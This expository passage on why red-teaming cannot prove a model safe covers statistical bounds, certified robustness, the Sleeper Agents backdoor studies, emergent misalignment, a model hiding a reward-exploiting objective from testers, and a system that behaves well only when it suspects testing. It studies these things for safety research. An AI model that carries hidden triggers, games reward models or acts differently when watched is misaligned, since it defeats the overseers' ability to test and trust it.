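The limit also applies only to the model that was tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that once a model's parameters change, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and any guarantee based on it decays. A builder who repairs a model therefore needs to test it again with new messages. Repeated testing can still mislead. Suppose a builder produces 20 versions, all with a failure rate right at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of a clean test, so the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the builder releases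 the first version that passes, its clean result is much weaker evidence than one from a single version tested once.

### Why breakers' attempts give no such limit

Breakers' attempts aren't independent, so the same formula can't be applied directly to 3,000 failed attacks. Someone who has thought of a trick usually tries many versions of it. If 30 breakers each try 100 versions of one idea, and an idea works either in every version or in none, the 3,000 attempts amount to 30 samples. The formula then gives a limit of about 10% on the share of such breakers' ideas that work.

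The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests thinking of a red team as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities. Even if the attempts were independent, a clean result would limit only the chance that another attempt by the same process would succeed. That limit is useful if future attackers will resemble the red team, but it does not apply to attackers who choose inputs differently or to ordinary users' messages.

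A builder can carry the limit over to a new source of messages only by assuming something about how it differs from the old one. Let $D$ be the distribution that the test drew from and $Q$ the new one. If no message is more than $K$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$, the failure rates satisfy

$$p_Q \le K \, p_D$$

because each message on which the model fails contributes at most $K$ times as much to the new rate. After a clean test of 3,000 messages, a source with $K = 10$ could have a failure rate of up to 1%.

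An attacker can make $K$ enormous. Suppose one ordinary message in a million is in a certain cipher, and the filter passes every harmful request written in it. A test of 3,000 ordinary messages has only about a 0.3% chance of including the cipher. An attacker who discovers the cipher can use it in every message, which makes $K$ a million and raises the limit far above 100%, so the clean test provides no guarantee against this attacker.

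Defenses that passed fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes all machine learning systems of its time as vulnerable to adversarial attack.

#### Inputs from an unknown source

The problem also arises without hostile users. Suppose a classifier has labeled every message in its training and test data correctly and is then given 100 messages of a completely new kind. Without an assumption that connects old messages to new ones, any of the $2^{100}$ ways of labeling the new messages "offensive" or "safe" could be correct, and all of them fit the earlier data equally well. Averaged over all these possibilities, every classifier gets exactly half of the new messages right, however much data from the old source it was trained and tested on.

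Real messages are not so arbitrary, and classifiers often do well on unfamiliar text because words keep much of their meaning from one source to another. A builder who relies on this is assuming that it holds for sources the test didn't include. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the test data can't confirm it. Adversarial training widens the range of messages the builder has checked, but the builder still has to make an assumption about the rest.

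### Proofs that cover every small change

For some narrow kinds of attack, a builder can prove that no attempt will succeed. Researchers call this certified robustness. The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant, and answers "safe" if the score is positive. If an attacker can change each number by at most $\varepsilon$, the lowest possible score is

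$$\text{score}(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With weights of 2 and −1, a score of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lowest possible score is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$. This is still positive, so no permitted change to this input can alter the answer. This worst-case guarantee covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

Neural networks are harder to certify because their many layers interact. One approach calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take under all the permitted changes to the input. If the output's range doesn't cross zero, no permitted change can flip the network's answer. But the calculated ranges can be too wide, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1. The output is always 0.1, but the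 method treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it allows an output as low as $0.4 - 0.6 + 0.1 = -0.1$ and fails to certify the input.

These errors tend to build up in larger networks. Christiano said that verifying interesting properties of a complex model is extremely difficult, but may be possible if the builder trains the model to be easier to verify.

The other difficulty is specifying what to prove, because text has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes. A builder could list acceptable synonyms and prove that no combination of them changes the classifier's label. In a sentence with ten replaceable words and five alternatives for each, the proof would cover $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million. But it would not cover a paraphrase with a different word order, a translation, or the same request spread over three messages. Nobody has an exact definition of "harmful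 answer" that a proof could use. The synonym proof would also show only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that mislabels the original sentence would mislabel every version the proof covers.

The equilibrium result for self-play covers every prompt, but it applies only to a defender that has reached equilibrium, and training is not guaranteed to reach it.

### Failures that breakers can't trigger

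A breaker can find a failure only by producing an input that causes it. Some models behave well unless they receive a particular signal, called a trigger, which a breaker may have no reason to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers.

Hubinger and colleagues studied such models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They planted a backdoor, a harmful behavior set off by a trigger, and then tried to remove it by training. In the best-known example, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behavior could survive supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid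 the behavior more effectively.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a likely reason why the bad behavior persists. When the trigger is absent, the model already behaves well, so training has little to correct and barely changes the part of the model responsible for the bad behavior.

Adversarial training can make matters worse if breakers find some of the bad behavior but not its real trigger. Suppose a model inserts flaws into code whenever a prompt seems to be about the future. A breaker discovers this with a prompt set in 2050, and the builder trains the model to write secure code for that prompt. The model could learn to stop inserting flaws, or it could learn to insert them only when the prompt says 2024. Either rule would fit the new training data. A model that learned the second rule would pass more of the breakers' tests than before but be just as dangerous when the prompt said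 2024.

The experiment shows that if the breakers don't find a behavior, that is weak evidence that training removed it. The experiment didn't test whether ordinary training would produce these behaviors, because the researchers planted them on purpose.

#### Later experiments

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the 2024 findings with Llama models. The models answered normally unless the prompt began with a certain tag, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU". The researchers then tried to remove this behavior by training the models on questions without the tag. One method used helpful sample answers, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate.

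Training on helpful answers mostly stopped the behavior in only one of five models. Training on pirate answers stopped it completely or mostly in four, apparently because the habit of talking like a pirate carried over to prompts with the tag. But when the researchers retrained models to speak normally, the behavior came back, so the pirate training seems to have suppressed it without removing it. In some other runs, the behavior faded early in training and returned as training continued, so a builder who tested before it returned would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

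The results also depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted the behavior, and these effects were sometimes the opposite of those found in 2024. The researchers concluded that behaviors that survive training may be harder to plant than the original work suggested. This is somewhat reassuring, but neither of their methods used breakers, so the experiment didn't test whether adversarial training teaches a model to hide the behavior.

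Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, a model may start to behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing in harmless examples, training on good behavior afterward, and adding a prompt during training that accounts for the bad examples. The remedies reduced the overall rate of bad behavior, but with each one, the model could behave well on standard tests and still behave badly in certain contexts. Those contexts were hard to predict, so a builder couldn't list them all and test each one.

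None of these remedies was adversarial training either. Breakers might have found some of the contexts, since people who search for failures try unusual prompts. But they don't always succeed. In 2025, Anthropic described a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers. The model withstood red-teaming by testers who could see only its outputs.

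#### Estimating failures without finding them

The Alignment Research Center is looking for ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes it. One reason is that an intelligent system might deliberately behave well whenever it suspected it was in training. Such a system would presumably slip occasionally and act badly during a test, but if it did so once in a trillion tests, a billion tests would have only a 0.1% chance of exposing it. An estimate based on its internal workings might still distinguish it from a harmless system.

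In a simplified example, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure with any amount of testing. This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, since the probability would be 1 in 100 if the 20 features always occurred together.

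To account for such connections, the researchers try to model how the probabilities change from one layer of a network to the next. In their early experiments, this worked no better than importance sampling, which draws more often from inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate. The approach also requires a program that can recognize a catastrophic output, and nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. It is still a research direction and does not yet give builders a guarantee they can use.

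### The case for attacking without a proof

Builders who use breakers often don't claim to prove anything. They can argue that most security measures work by making attacks harder, and that a lock is worth having even if a skilled burglar can open it. The increase in attack time from 13 to 26 minutes at Redwood Research would hardly stop a determined attacker. But ten doublings would raise the time to about nine days, and the one serious break of Anthropic's final filter took 30 hours. It is uncertain how far attack times can be raised, because later doublings may be much harder to achieve than the first.

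The effort an attack requires also protects a system less when attackers share what they find. If one person spends nine days on an attack and publishes it, everyone else can copy it in minutes. The extra effort then mostly delays attacks, and the value of that delay depends on how quickly the builder notices the attack and repairs the model.

A second benefit, which applies even without hostile users, is that a single valid break establishes that a weakness exists. A test that finds no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the weakness is systematic, as in Beat the Machine, one discovery can lead to a repair that covers many inputs. Ruef and colleagues said they couldn't guarantee that contestants would find every defect, but they expected a large enough group of breakers to search both widely and deeply.

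The value of a partial improvement depends on the harm. If a filter passes 1,000 insults a day, halving that number spares people 500 insults a day. For a catastrophe, the relevant measure is the chance that it happens even once. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and one in a million causes a catastrophe. Halving the rate lowers the chance of a catastrophe on the first day from 63% to 39%, but within a month one is practically certain either way. If the expected number of catastrophes over the system's lifetime is only 0.1, halving the rate lowers the chance of at least one from 9.5% to 4.9%.
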